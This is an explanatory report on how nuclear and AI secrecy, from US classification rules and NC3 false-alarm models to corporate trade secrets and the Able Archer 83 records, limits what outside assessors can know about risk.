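# How military, state and corporate secrecy limits outside assessment of AI and nuclear risk

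## What is secret, and what would an outside assessor need to know?

Outside assessors of nuclear and AI risk try to judge how likely nuclear war is, and how dangerous military AI and the most capable commercial AI models may be, without access to the evidence that governments and companies keep secret. They include academic researchers, journalists and interested citizens, who work from declassified papers, official testimony, leaks, published test results and models of their own. Governments classify some of the evidence they lack, restricting it by law or order to people with official permission to see it. Companies own some of it too, and may keep it confidential for as long as they like.

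How much secrecy limits an assessor depends on the question. One fairly narrow question is how likely a false warning of missile attack is to lead the United States or Russia to launch nuclear weapons. To answer it, an assessor would need to know how often false warnings occur, how well the sensors and crews tell them from real ones, what rules govern the steps between a warning and a launch, and what each side believes about the other's intentions when the warning comes.

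### From a false warning to a launch

The US government receives warnings of attack, and orders and restrains its nuclear forces, through the sensors, communication links, procedures and people that make up its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of an official handbook, lists five functions of NC3. Situation monitoring means watching for attacks and following forces and events around the world. Planning produces the options for using the weapons, decision-making covers the consultations before an order, force direction carries out the order, and force management keeps weapons and crews assigned, trained and in repair. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 cites an estimate that it includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Shanahan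 (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, puts the number owned by the Air Force alone at more than 100. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, adds that even the fullest descriptions leave out many conventional networks and sensors that feed into the nuclear ones, or could. This makes it hard for an outsider to tell what belongs to NC3, let alone judge how well it works.

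The warning process is better documented. Infrared satellites look for the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile as an object in flight. Because the two kinds of sensor rely on different physics, an event that fools one should not usually fool the other. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, set out what happens next. The two US senators had investigated a run of false alerts, and they described three levels of conference call:

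- In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts evaluate an ambiguous or threatening signal.
- If the head of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian warning command, sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
- If the threat persists, a missile attack conference brings in the President. Nobody had ever convened one when the senators wrote.

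The President then decides alone. Advisers may give advice, but they must transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command and control.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, turned this sequence into a calculation. In its simplest form:

*mistaken launches per year = false alarms per year × chance that an alarm reaches the leader × chance that the leader launches*

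The model calculates this separately for calm periods and crises, weights each by its share of the time, and adds the two. In a crisis it also counts first-level alarms that are still unexplained when the decision time runs out. The decision time is how long a leader has before arriving missiles could prevent a coordinated counterattack. If crews take *y* minutes on average to explain an alarm, and the leader has *w* minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is *e*<sup>−*w*/*y*</sup>. The model's middle value for *y* is 3.5 minutes. American leaders facing land-based missiles would have about 20 minutes, and about 3 alarms in 1,000 would still be unexplained by then. Against missiles from a submarine near the coast, the most likely decision time is 3.25 minutes, and about 40 alarms in 100 would still be unexplained. For Russian leaders facing a nearby submarine,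 the model sets the decision time at practically zero.

Small changes in the inputs therefore matter a great deal, and the quality of the inputs varies. One input is the number of alarms. Public American figures for 1977 to 1983 show between 43 and 255 first-level conferences a year over possible threats, and either none or two a year at the second level. Barrett and colleagues noted in 2013 that NORAD had released no false alarm rates since the mid-1980s, and their main analysis assumed that the old range still held. Some records never existed. Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false messages produced by its own computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen thought this might happen two or three times a year, and even a senator with full access got the same guess as everyone else.

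Outsiders have descriptions of only a handful of incidents involving sensors and crews. On June 3, 1980, a faulty circuit filled the displays at two command posts with missiles that did not exist. The crews concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and different command posts were seeing different things. Their response is reassuring, but one incident does not give a failure rate, and the senators also asked whether the same crews could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. The Department of Defense says that the requirements for NC3 have become measurable criteria, and that it evaluates performance against them through exercises, testing and analysis. The scores would be close to what an assessor needs, but they are not public.

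The decision rules are public only in outline. Anyone can read who has the authority to launch and who joins the call, but not what evidence counts as enough. For that, Barrett and colleagues relied on a 1993 account by the nuclear scholar Bruce Blair, who reported that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and treated positive signs from any two as grounds for high confidence. Under such a rule, intelligence that an attack was likely could combine with one faulty sensor to produce a confident warning, so an outside assessor has good reason to ask whether the rule still applies.

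What the adversary believes is the hardest input of all. The 2013 model assumed that Russian warning systems and procedures work much like American ones, despite some known differences, and it had little choice. Even what the two governments had told each other could stay hidden for decades. A protocol of September 1976 updated the agreement on the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that it appears to have been entirely secret until a presidential library released it in 2013. (The Archive is a private research institute that obtains and publishes declassified documents.)

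One input is missing for a reason other than secrecy. The model gives equal weight to every value from 0 to 1 for the chance that a leader would launch on a false warning during a crisis, because the modelers knew of no case that seemed applicable. The final estimate of the yearly probability of such a war has a 90 percent interval from 0.0002 to 0.07, a 350-fold range. The inputs that contributed most to this spread include the decision times and the yearly number of second-level alarms, which governments know better than outsiders do, and the leader's choice, which nobody knows. Secrecy therefore explains only part of the spread.

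To estimate AI risk, an assessor similarly needs to know what a system can do, how often it fails or behaves dangerously, how well the safeguards catch these problems, and who is using the system for what. The table lists some of these facts alongside the nuclear inputs.

| Risk | Input | Who holds it | Public, partly public or secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Number of false warnings a year | NORAD and its foreign counterparts | Partly public: US counts for 1977–83 |
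| Nuclear | Test performance of sensors and crews | Armed forces | Secret, apart from a few described incidents |
| Nuclear | Who may order a launch, and who advises | Heads of government, defense ministries | Public for the United States |
| Nuclear | How much evidence counts as an attack | Warning commands, political leaders | Secret; scholars have reconstructed older rules |
| Nuclear | What the adversary's leaders believe | Those leaders; intelligence agencies hold estimates | Secret |
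| AI | Abilities of released models | Companies, users, independent testers | Partly public: outsiders can run their own tests |
| AI | Abilities of unreleased models | Companies, some government testers | Secret unless the company publishes |
| AI | Results of classified government tests | Testing agencies, sometimes the developer | Secret |
| AI | Failures during a company's internal use | Companies | Partly public: what companies choose to report |
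| AI | Error rates of military AI in the field | Armed forces, contractors | Mostly secret |

### How the US government restricts information

Congress has legislated on parts of US classification policy, but presidents have more regularly set the rules, through executive orders, on who may classify information, who may see it and when it becomes public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, sets three levels of classification by the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to national security for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret.

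A security clearance is official permission to see information up to a given level. The number of potential critics is much smaller than the roughly 1.25 million people who held a Top Secret clearance in 2019, because a clearance does not give access to every file at its level. Holders must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their work requires the particular information. A military pilot with a Secret clearance, for example, may read only the documents that bear on the pilot's own orders. Special access programs limit a subject to a small number of approved people and add security measures beyond the usual ones for that level. A parallel system, sensitive compartmented information, protects intelligence sources and methods.

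These divisions make it hard for anyone, even inside the government, to estimate the risk of a whole system. The alarm records may be in one compartment, the intelligence on the adversary in a second and the war plans in a third. Combining information can also raise its classification, and a complete risk assessment has to combine it. For example, officials may classify each technical capability of a weapon as Secret but a document that lists them all as Top Secret.

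A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, governs nuclear weapons information. It defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it and wherever, without the official decision that ordinary classification requires. Lawyers call this the "born secret" rule. As written, it covers even a weapon design that a private citizen works out from library books. Its constitutionality is unsettled because the one court test, over a magazine article in 1979, ended without a definitive ruling.

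For someone assessing accidents, Formerly Restricted Data matters more than Restricted Data. Despite its name, it is still classified. The Departments of Defense and Energy can jointly move information into this category if it mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons. The category includes the size of the stockpile, where weapons are deployed, and weapon safety and storage.

The two nuclear categories also have no default date for release. Since the Clinton administration, other documents have been declassified by default after 25 years, unless the agency that produced them reviews them and finds that they must stay secret. But the default does not by itself make a document available to readers. The order of 2009 set up a National Declassification Center to clear a backlog of more than 400 million pages.

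Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is not classified, but the government may still withhold it. Agencies once used more than 100 labels for such material, including "For Official Use Only", and a 2010 order was meant to merge them. Anyone may request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but an agency can refuse to release a classified record under the national security exemption, and it can often withhold CUI under other exemptions, such as those for privacy, law enforcement or commercial information. A maintenance report or a safety review may therefore be withheld even though no official ever judged that its release would damage national security.

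### What companies keep to themselves

AI companies have no classification levels, but they have other ways to keep information secret. In US law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Training methods can qualify, as can a model's weights, the numbers set by training that the model uses to compute its outputs. Internal test results may also qualify. Protection lasts as long as the information stays secret, and no archive is responsible for releasing it after 25 years. FOIA does not apply to companies, and it exempts trade secrets they have given to federal agencies.

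Employees, contractors and outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements, in which they promise not to reveal what they learn. A breach ordinarily leads to a lawsuit. Depending on the agreement's wording, an evaluator who finds something alarming may be free to tell only the company.

Once a company releases an AI model, outsiders can put thousands of questions to it and publish what they find. Nobody outside NORAD has ever had that kind of evidence about its warning computers. In this respect, a released AI model is easier to assess than a nuclear arsenal. Before release, or if the company keeps the model for its own use, outsiders cannot test it this way, and the public depends on what the company reports.

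State and corporate secrecy now overlap. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models." Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," but the order does not require them to publish the results. To see a result, an outsider might need consent from both the government, because the test is classified, and the company, because it owns the model.

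### Other nuclear states

The United States dominates accounts of nuclear secrecy because its system is the best documented, which doesn't show that its weapons are the most accident-prone. Much less is public about other countries' systems. Russia publishes a statement of its nuclear doctrine, and specialists have described its warning system in some detail. But while Barrett and colleagues had seven years of American alarm counts, they could cite only two Soviet or Russian incidents that reached a comparable level: a satellite false alarm in 1983 and the launch of a Norwegian research rocket in 1995.

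China promises not to use nuclear weapons first but does not publish how many it has. Pakistan has named the body that controls its weapons, the National Command Authority, but has never published a full doctrine. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. North Korea passed a law in 2022 that lists the conditions for nuclear use, but it discloses next to nothing about the equipment and crews that would have to recognize those conditions. None of these four countries has published a count of false warnings, which is the first number in the American calculation, so an estimate of the risk of a war involving them has to begin without it.

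## Why do governments and companies keep this information secret?

The strongest arguments for secrecy start from the fact that a foreign military can read anything an outside researcher can. One aim is to stop others from building nuclear weapons. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the US government could restrict dangerous AI, recounts that physicists began to withhold results before the military asked them to. The most important paper they held back reported that graphite would work very well as a moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so that the chain reaction continues. German scientists measured graphite's suitability incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Their program might have gone quite differently if they had read the American result.

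Secrecy also protects the forces that would retaliate after an attack. Missile submarines deter only while the adversary cannot find them, and leaders who are sure they can strike back later have less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. Some secrecy therefore probably lowers the risk that outside assessors worry about. Methods of finding submarines also depend on secrecy. According to *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines with great success in the 1960s. Then a spy ring told the Soviets about the tracking, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability.

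Publishing a fact can also expose an intelligence source by revealing how a government learned it. An adversary can then change a code or arrest an informant.

Weak points in warning and command systems may be the most sensitive subject. Green and Long cite East German intelligence sources on Canopy Wing, an alleged American program of the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. The United States kept it secret because the Soviets could probably have repaired the flaws fairly easily had they known about them. If a government published the faults in its own warning system, adversaries might exploit them before its engineers could fix them.

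### Why rivals cannot simply tell each other the truth

Secrecy between rivals harms both sides. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon imagined two states in a dispute over something worth $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them $20. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if both are certain of victory, each expects war to be worth $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much. With these costs, a split can satisfy both sides only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.4 or less.

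Secrets can lead rational leaders to disagree in this way, because each side knows things about its own forces that the other does not. Both would gain from sharing this information, but Fearon argues that they don't share it because each also has an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose state B can announce which interests it would fight for before state A decides how much to take. If A believed the announcements, B would always make the one that led A to take the least, no matter how unwilling B was to fight. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement, and the risk of war is the same as if B had stayed silent.

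A government may keep its military strength secret because rivals would not believe a bare claim, and proving the claim would reveal its plans. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister truthfully warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Ten years earlier, Russian leaders had believed that they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Telling Russia this would not have helped, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

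Some signals are informative because they involve sacrifices or risks that a bluffing state would hesitate to accept. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, stationing forces abroad and making commitments that would be politically damaging to break. Even statements that involve little sacrifice or risk can have some credibility between states that deal with each other often enough to build reputations. But signals that involve greater sacrifice or risk, such as mobilization, can themselves make war more likely.

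### When a state reveals a weapon

Governments keep some military capabilities secret because, unlike tanks, they may stop working once an adversary understands them. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) call these "clandestine capabilities" and propose that a government deciding whether to reveal one weigh how hard it would be to replace and how easily the adversary could counter it. Canopy Wing was a clear case for concealment because it would have been hard to replace and easy to counter. But after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defense communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The ability to intercept low-level voice traffic was hardly unique, and the Soviets would have found it expensive to change their procedures. Green and Long argue that the same two factors govern disclosure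 in long peacetime competitions, where earlier scholars had seen little reason for states to reveal such capabilities.

Governments can also show that a weapon works while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective and fed them false details of the technology. In *Article Review 145*, a response to Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) recommends this kind of partial disclosure, and adds that a weapon kept completely hidden may perform badly because its crews never practice with it under realistic conditions. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken considers disclosures meant to provoke a rival into spending money on defenses against something it only partly understands.

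If governments tend to reveal the systems that still work once others know about them and hide the ones that don't, the public record is a biased sample. An outside assessor who judges a country's systems by the ones it has revealed will probably think they are more robust than they are.

### Why inspection can expose a state to attack

Inspection might seem to solve the problem, since inspectors need not take anyone's word. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a model of when it can. One state could secretly arm, and another monitors it under an agreement. Leaving out the discounting of later gains, the first state will keep its promise only if

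*(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k*

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that monitors detect the attempt, G is the gain from having the new arms, and k is the cost of trying. S is the largest reward the agreement can offer for compliance. The bracket on the left is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because it succeeds and everyone sees the new arms or because monitors catch it first.

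Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.1, G is 50, k is 1 and S is 8. Monitors must then have at least a 44 percent chance of detecting an attempt, a minimum that Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If spies and satellites detect only 20 percent of attempts, inspectors have to make up the difference. But inspectors would also see things such as the layout of a base or the condition of its defenses. If the monitoring state would learn enough to make an attack worthwhile from any inspection good enough to detect 30 percent of attempts, the agreement fails the security requirement. No level of inspection then satisfies both sides, although both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

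Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after 1991, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. Between the wars, the most successful agreement limited large warships, which spies could count without permission. Other scholars have given more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that the trade-off also contributes to domestic opposition, since hawks oppose agreements largely because the other side refuses the monitoring that would satisfy them.

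Two nuclear states might agree that AI may help detect missiles, but that no software may send an attack warning to leaders until a crew has examined the sensor data. To verify this, inspectors would want to read the software, trace its links to the communication lines and run it on recorded data. They would learn how faint a rocket plume must be for the system to miss it, what kinds of cloud or reflection confuse it, and which lines carry the warning. With a copy of the trained model, the inspecting state's engineers could search for a flight path that it misclassifies or a decoy that triggers a false warning. Each state would know that a rival able to blind its warning system would have less to fear from striking first.

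The inspectors would also have to keep returning, since operators could install a different version of the software within minutes of their departure. The agreement therefore needs far more transparency than its parties can tolerate. Coe and Vaynman expect similar trouble with cyber weapons, which, unlike warships, are neither large nor easy to distinguish from civilian equipment.

The two states might agree to share less, such as by watching each other's crews handle simulated alarms or exchanging yearly counts of false warnings. A count reveals little about how to fool a sensor, and the United States has published its own before. But each state would have to trust the other's count unless it had a way to check it.

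### What official statements are worth

Suppose an outsider thinks a country's warning system is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and an official then calls it reliable. If officials would say this 95 percent of the time when it was true and 90 percent of the time when it was false, the outsider's confidence that the system is reliable should rise from 50 percent to about 51. Promises of restraint, such as a pledge to keep a human in the loop for any use of nuclear weapons, are similarly weak evidence, because a government would have reason to make them whether or not it meant them.

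Such statements may well be true, as Russia's warning was in 1914, but they are weak evidence because the speaker would probably make them either way. Admissions that embarrass the speaker are more informative, as are commitments that would be hard to fake. NORAD, for instance, had no obvious motive to invent its failure to keep records of false computer messages.

Silence is also weak evidence, and outsiders who read every refusal to disclose as a sign of hidden danger repeat a mistake American intelligence agencies made in 2002. The agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. The lack of direct evidence did not make them doubt this, because Iraq was known to be good at concealment.

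### Secrecy as regulation

Governments sometimes keep information from the public that their rivals already have, so strategy does not explain all secrecy. The 1976 hotline protocol was secret even though Moscow was a party to it. In the 1940s, American codebreakers on the Venona project began to read Soviet espionage messages. Soviet authorities soon found out, but the American public did not until the 1990s.

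Venona's release owed much to a bipartisan commission that Congress created in 1994 under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) treats secrecy as a form of government regulation in which the public "cannot know the extent or the content of the regulation." A factory owner can read a pollution rule, calculate what it costs and complain, but someone who lacks a classified report often does not know that it exists. The commission accepted that some secrecy is vital to save lives and conduct diplomacy, but it objected to excessive secrecy, which leaves policymakers poorly informed and lets agencies escape responsibility.

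Individual officials have an incentive to overclassify. They may lose their careers for failing to classify a sensitive paragraph, but will probably face no consequences for classifying a harmless one. Secrecy can also hide waste and illegality. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), Lauren Harper accuses administrations of both parties of exploiting secrecy to avoid scrutiny.

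Most decisions to classify information involve no new judgment about whether its release would cause harm. In fiscal year 2016, officials made 39,240 original classification decisions and 55.2 million derivative ones, in which someone reuses or summarizes already classified material, according to figures relayed by Price (2017) in *National Archives*. That is about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one, so an overcautious original decision can be repeated many times. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported that the system cost the government an estimated $16.89 billion that year and industry a further $1.27 billion.

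More recent figures are less complete. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counts 1,661 officials with authority to classify information originally. At one agency, the four people who held this authority had not used it in nearly 15 years. Inspectors examined nine classification guides, which tell staff what to classify and why, and found faults in eight. They also found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent of 161 classified documents. The most common fault was a missing list of sources, so the 34 percent is not a rate of overclassification. The office describes overclassification as a longstanding, systemic problem but does not estimate how many documents should never have been classified. It also warns that agencies' cost figures fluctuate too much to support firm conclusions. For example, reported spending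 on clearance investigations fell from $1.5 billion in 2021 to about $300 million in 2023, then rose to $983 million in 2024.

Even high-level support does not guarantee release. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) criticizes the continued classification of 17 interview transcripts from the September 11 commission, against that commission's wishes. Reform has also been slow. The Moynihan Commission's main recommendation was a law to govern classification, and the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy* describes the bill its congressional members introduced, the Government Secrecy Act. About 20 years later, in testimony published by the blog Unredacted, a witness was still asking Congress for such a law and reported that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes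 new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) describes a 2026 Pentagon legislative proposal that would let the defense secretary withhold controlled unclassified information, potentially including a wide range of defense records.

### Does secrecy about arsenals make war more likely?

In *Nuclear secrecy does not equal nuclear security, says analyst Matt Korda*, Korda agrees that instructions for building or acquiring a nuclear weapon should stay classified. He objects to secrecy about how many weapons governments have, where they are and how governments plan to use them. Rivals who lack these facts may assume the worst, build more weapons and misjudge each other in a crisis. Korda quotes Jon Wolfsthal, a former arms control official in the Obama White House, who argues that if the United States has a force that can survive an attack and retaliate, publishing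 how many weapons it has does not help an adversary.

Defenders of ambiguity reply that uncertainty deters attack. Holmes observes that China benefits politically from impressive new warships while outsiders cannot tell how well they would fight. The argument is stronger for a small nuclear arsenal. An attacker who believes it has located all 20 of a country's warheads may still hold back for fear that there is another. Wolfsthal's reasoning fits the United States, whose force is large and partly at sea, much better than a country whose few weapons survive mainly because nobody is sure where they are.

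Secrecy sometimes leads rivals to assume the worst, as it did with Iraq in 2003. It can also hide a country's strength, and in 1904 Russia badly underestimated a secretive Japan. Both errors contributed to wars. Korda's case is therefore strongest for disclosing facts that would correct an exaggerated fear without helping anyone target the weapons. A country's total number of warheads may qualify, particularly where outsiders can already estimate it fairly well, but a list of their locations does not.

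### Company secrets and the proposal to classify AI research

AI companies keep secrets for some of the same reasons as governments, and also to protect themselves from competitors and lawsuits. A competitor that learned how a company had trained its best model could save months of expensive experiments. Internal test results can become evidence in a lawsuit, especially if they show that the company knew of a danger before someone was hurt. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without paying for its training and could try to remove its safeguards, so companies say little about how they protect the weights. Publishing detailed findings on misuse, such as a prompt that reliably extracts instructions for a weapon, could help people who want to do harm.

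These motives justify different amounts of secrecy. Fear of misuse is a reason to withhold a dangerous prompt, but hardly a reason to withhold how often the safeguards failed. Liability and competition give a company reasons to withhold the failure rate too, and outsiders usually cannot tell which motive led it to do so. A company's assurance that its model is safe partly resembles the kind of announcement Fearon describes, which carries no penalty if false. But US law punishes companies for deceiving customers and investors, and outsiders can test some of the claims once a model is on sale.

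Some policy researchers want the government to add legal secrecy. Mark and Scher examine a scheme modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, under which agencies could classify AI research and scientists could publish it only after the government had declassified it. Releasing a model would require separate government approval. The purpose would be to keep dangerous methods from rival states, criminals and terrorists, and to slow work toward systems that nobody can control. As a precedent, they note that no non-state group has been widely reported to have a nuclear weapon, though they allow that secrecy's role may have been indirect. A bomb also requires scarce material and large industrial plants, and the basic science was public before the Second World War. AI needs expensive chips, but its researchers work in many countries and have already published a great deal.

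In the United States, the main legal obstacle to restricting the publication of AI research is the First Amendment. A rule that forbids scientists to publish is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has heard it, and courts presume such bans unconstitutional. According to Mark and Scher, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That would be hard to prove for a training method, which does no harm until someone spends heavily on using it. They expect the amendment to protect academic research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. It likely protects algorithms but not model weights, so controls on releasing weights would be easier to defend in court than controls on papers.

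Legal precedent gives limited guidance. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, challenged a rule that required a license to publish it. A district court sided with him, but the dispute never reached the Supreme Court, and Mark and Scher do not regard the ruling as binding. The "born secret" rule for nuclear data is also legally unsettled. Congress would probably have to pass a new law in any case, and agencies might write the detailed rules too slowly to keep up with the research.

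The effect of such a law on outside assessors would depend largely on how closely it followed the nuclear rule. An AI rule as broad as "born secret" could make it illegal for an independent researcher to publish the discovery of a dangerous ability in a model already on sale.

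## How complete is the public record of nuclear accidents and false alarms?

Estimating nuclear risk from history requires a list of close calls, meaning accidents, false alarms and crises that could have led to a nuclear detonation or a nuclear war. The public list is incomplete even for the United States, which has released far more than any other nuclear state. Some events became public within days, and others only after half a century. Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in 1983, shows how slowly such evidence can emerge and that a government can withdraw it after release.

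### What happened in November 1983

Able Archer was a yearly exercise in which NATO headquarters practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Staff exchanged messages, but no armies maneuvered. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet forces attacked Western Europe with chemical weapons, and NATO eventually answered with nuclear strikes. The exercise came at a bad time, because the Soviets had shot down a Korean airliner in September, the United States had invaded Grenada in October, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe.

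Parts of the exercise were also new. A British intelligence summary quoted by the National Security Archive (2025) dates the exercise to November 2–11. NATO had substantially changed its message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war, and messages sent beforehand moved its forces, on paper, from normal readiness to general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

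The Soviet air force reacted in a way Western intelligence had not seen during earlier exercises. Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for US Air Forces in Europe, described the reaction five years later in a memo, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021) reproduces. On the morning of November 5 he read a National Security Agency report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert three days earlier, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and hold it at 30 minutes' readiness. If the order applied throughout East Germany, it covered at least 108 aircraft. One squadron asked to leave off a jamming pod because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts took this to mean that the crews were loading a combination of live weapons they had never loaded before.

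Perroots's commander asked him whether to raise the alert level of American forces, and he advised against it because he thought the evidence insufficient. On December 2, three weeks after the exercise ended, the NSA reported that the Soviet 4th Air Army had also gone on alert, and that this had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons." The agency could not pass this on earlier because of the nature of its source. Perroots wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised had he known this in November.

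### How the story came out

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, gave the first account of fear in Moscow over the Able Archer 83 exercise. By March 1984 British intelligence officers were writing of an "unprecedented Soviet reaction" to it. Margaret Thatcher ordered officials to consider urgently how to raise the matter with Washington, as the National Security Archive's *British Documents Confirm UK Alerted US to Danger of Able Archer 83* (2013) recounts.

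In May and August 1984, two formal American intelligence estimates concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict and that their talk of war was propaganda. The State Department then asked for a version of the first estimate that it could show to NATO allies. According to Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, that version left out every mention of Able Archer and of the Soviet response, even though some of those allies had taken part in the exercise.

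The public first heard of the episode in 1988. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles traces the story to the last chapter of *The Storm Birds*, a book about Soviet defectors by the journalist Gordon Brook-Shepherd. The chapter cites no sources but appears to rest on Gordievsky's recollections. Gordievsky published a fuller version two years later with the historian Christopher Andrew.

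The argument continued in secret inside the government. In January 1989, shortly before retiring as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Perroots sent his memo to senior officials. It prompted an inquiry by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent body that the White House appoints. The Board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It concluded in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger." The Board thought the 1984 estimates given to President Reagan had understated the risk. Its main complaint was that the analysts had settled on one explanation without asking how much harm would follow if it was wrong.

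Outsiders learned of this report in 1991, when the journalist Don Oberdorfer mentioned it in a book, but could not read it for another 24 years. The National Security Archive requested it in 2004. An agency that officials would not name held up the review, and an interagency appeals panel secured the report's release in October 2015, after what the Archive counts as a 12-year fight. Nearly all the signals intelligence and much of the British role are still redacted in the released copy.

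Britain has released less. The National Security Archive's *First Page of Paramount Able Archer 83 Report Declassified by British Archive* (2014) reports that the British archives released a single page of the main British report, "The Detection of Soviet Preparations for War Against NATO." In November 2015 a member of Parliament asked the government to release a related intelligence paper, and a minister refused, citing national security. The National Security Archive's *Why the Key Able Archer 83 Report Should Be Released* (2015) objects that the Cabinet Office claimed a blanket exemption for the main report without reviewing it, despite having promised to do so.

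### How a published document became secret again

The National Security Archive also sought the memo that had started the American inquiry, a highly classified letter by Leonard Perroots, then director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency could not find its copy. The Archive's *Able Archer 83 Project Postings* dates the failed search to 2017 and the resulting lawsuit to 2019. In February 2021, the State Department published almost the whole letter in an appendix to *Foreign Relations of the United States*, its official documentary history, using a copy from CIA files. The appendix also contained a reply by two senior CIA officials, who called the Soviet alert "worrisome" and conceded that another officer in Perroots's position might have recommended a precautionary American alert, which could have led to serious escalation.

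The National Security Archive asked the CIA for the original, partly because a transcription may leave out the list of people who received a document. In April 2022 the CIA released the cover letter and blacked out the entire memo. The Archive compared the two versions and showed that the CIA had censored even the opening paragraph, which was marked unclassified (National Security Archive, 2022).

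The courts sided with the CIA. An agency normally loses the right to withhold information under FOIA once it has officially disclosed it. Judge Childs (2024), in *National Security Archive v. CIA*, wrote for the appeals court that the disclosure must come from the agency that receives the request. Here the State Department had published the text, and classified declarations established that the CIA had not been involved in the disclosure, even though the published volume thanked CIA staff for full access to their records. Childs added that further disclosure can still harm national security after information has become public. The CIA had argued that the memo would tend to reveal intelligence methods that remain usable, and the memo does give the titles and dates of reports based on intercepts. But those details had been published three years before the ruling, so any foreign intelligence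 service could already have copied them.

The whole volume disappeared from the State Department's website in 2022. When it returned in January 2025, 15 pages on Able Archer were missing, although the court had not ordered anyone to remove the published text. Nate Jones reported the deletion in the *Washington Post*, in *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*. He was not a neutral observer, since he had spent more than a decade at the Archive and had fought for these records himself. The department confirmed the removal to him, attributed it to the lawsuit and said that it "was not required to provide public notice."

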